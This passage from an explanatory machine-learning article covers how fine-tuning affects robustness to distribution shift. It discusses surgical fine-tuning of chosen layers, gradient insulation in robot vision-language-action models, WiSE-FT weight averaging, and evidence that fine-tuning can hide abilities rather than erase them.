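Freezing some layers also prevents the head and the features from changing together. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took networks already trained on a task and fine-tuned different parts of them on a small amount of labelled data from new conditions, to test which layers to train. The table shows accuracy under the new conditions for a CLIP transformer.

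| Layers trained on the new data | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Input layer only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Head only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Slides from a new hospital differ mainly in colour and lighting, so adjusting the input layer can correct the difference before it reaches the rest of the network. In a new region, the shapes and spacing of buildings change, and later layers represent these features. Training only the head worked best for spurious correlations, much as in deep feature reweighting.

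Keeping the early layers fixed is therefore not always the right way to preserve pretraining. Lee and colleagues also proved that, for a two-layer linear network and a small enough target dataset, training only the first layer can reach zero error under the new conditions, while full fine-tuning never does. Full fine-tuning changes the head to fit the few new examples, so the head no longer fits features missing from those examples. This result supports the distortion theory, because freezing the head also avoids a mismatch between the head and the features.

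But the experiments measure adaptation to known conditions rather than robustness to unseen ones. The advantage also shrank with more target data, and choosing the best layers required labelled validation images. An automatic method that trains layers faster when their gradients are large relative to their weights matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets the team tried.

### New modules in robot models

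Recent work on robot control tests the claim that a new, untrained module damages pretrained layers. Vision-language-action models combine a backbone pretrained on images and text with an "action expert", which produces movements and often starts from random weights. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that gradients from the action expert made robots worse at following instructions. One robot was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

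Their remedy stops the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, so that errors from this untrained module don't change the backbone's features. The backbone still learns about movement by predicting actions as if they were words. In homes and kitchens that the robots had not seen in training, this worked better than letting the gradients through. Freezing the backbone altogether failed, with 0% performance in one test, because its pretraining had not taught it what a robot needs.

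Later results are consistent with this. *Wiring Matters* (2026) added a new head to a robot model and tested it on simulated tasks. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time when the head's gradients could not reach the backbone. When they could, it succeeded 85.5% of the time, 7.6 points less than with no such head. Performance fell on tasks that depended on understanding the instruction, but not on tasks that only required recognizing an object. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), action modules that started from pretrained language-model weights did better under changed conditions than ones that started from random weights. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) uses a simpler protection, freezing the vision layers and the lower half of the language layers.

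### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another remedy lets fine-tuning change the weights and then reverses part of the change. The best-known version, WiSE-FT, uses the weights

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α lies between 0 and 1. This requires a pretrained model, such as CLIP, that can already do the task to some degree.

In the invented example, suppose the pretrained network has the correct head of 2, and fine-tuning from a new head of 0 produced v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Averaging the two networks' parameters equally gives v = 1.63 and b₁ = 1.30. The score for the familiar input is then 2.11, close to the correct 2, and the score for the unfamiliar input rises from 1.25 to 1.63.

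The results for CLIP are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists WiSE-FT at 81.7% on ImageNet, with an average of 64.4% on four shifted test sets. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a CLIP model of the same design, it also reached 81.7% on ImageNet but averaged 48.1% on four shifted test sets. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different training runs.

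The average has to include the pretrained weights. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, reports that an earlier attempt averaged two fine-tuned models and so never moved back towards the pretrained one. The pretrained model must also be good at the task. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), WiSE-FT improved every tested method on shifts between image styles, where CLIP was already strong, but worsened results on iWildCam, where CLIP was weak.

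Averaging can also fail when fine-tuning has not reduced accuracy. In *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), models learned to answer questions about pictures, and ordinary fine-tuning improved both ID and OOD accuracy. WiSE-FT then lowered both. The paper suggests that fine-tuning did no harm because it kept the structure and loss function of pretraining. This fits the distortion theory, since the model needs no new, randomly initialized head.

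*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found, however, that preserving a model's pretrained weights, features or scores doesn't improve OOD robustness for every architecture. It argues for preserving the model's behaviour on simulated OOD inputs instead. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) improved both ID and OOD accuracy by reweighting components of the change that fine-tuning had made to a single model, so some of that change evidently wasn't useful even for the task itself.

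### Whether fine-tuning removes abilities or hides them

A network that performs worse after fine-tuning may still have the ability it seems to have lost. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b* in strings that each had one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

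Networks that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned this shortcut and seemed to lose the ability to count a. But when the team removed 5 to 15 neurons, the networks could count a again and became worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small change from fine-tuning a "wrapper" around an intact ability. Networks that had often counted b in pretraining mostly avoided the shortcut, as long as the fine-tuning data contained some exceptions to it. This supports the view that pretraining on a core feature helps a network learn from counterexamples.

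The team found a similar effect in language models that write short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, 12% of the stories had a twist at the start of this retraining and 56% after 30 steps. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

These findings partly conflict with the feature-distortion explanation, in which fine-tuning changes the pretrained features themselves. The learning rate may explain some of the difference. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and the higher rate sometimes damaged the original ability. Their tasks were also much simpler than image recognition.

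Under both accounts, poor performance doesn't prove that the useful features are gone. In the invented example, b₂ keeps its correct value throughout fine-tuning, and the error on (0, 1) comes from a head that no longer fits b₂.

Ruiz and colleagues found signs of the same mismatch in a much larger model. They fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on sequences of ten tasks, replaying examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. Under familiar conditions, success on earlier tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points on average. When the lighting, camera angle, wording or other conditions changed, success on those tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks.

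The team then trained linear models to read the position of the robot's gripper from the network's features. Linear models trained under familiar conditions did badly under changed ones, while those trained under the changed conditions recovered much of the information. The features still contained the position, but in a form that a linear model trained on familiar data could not read well. The study covers one model with one random seed and shows a correlation, not a cause. Success on the familiar tasks gave almost no sign of this loss, so engineers need to test for it separately.
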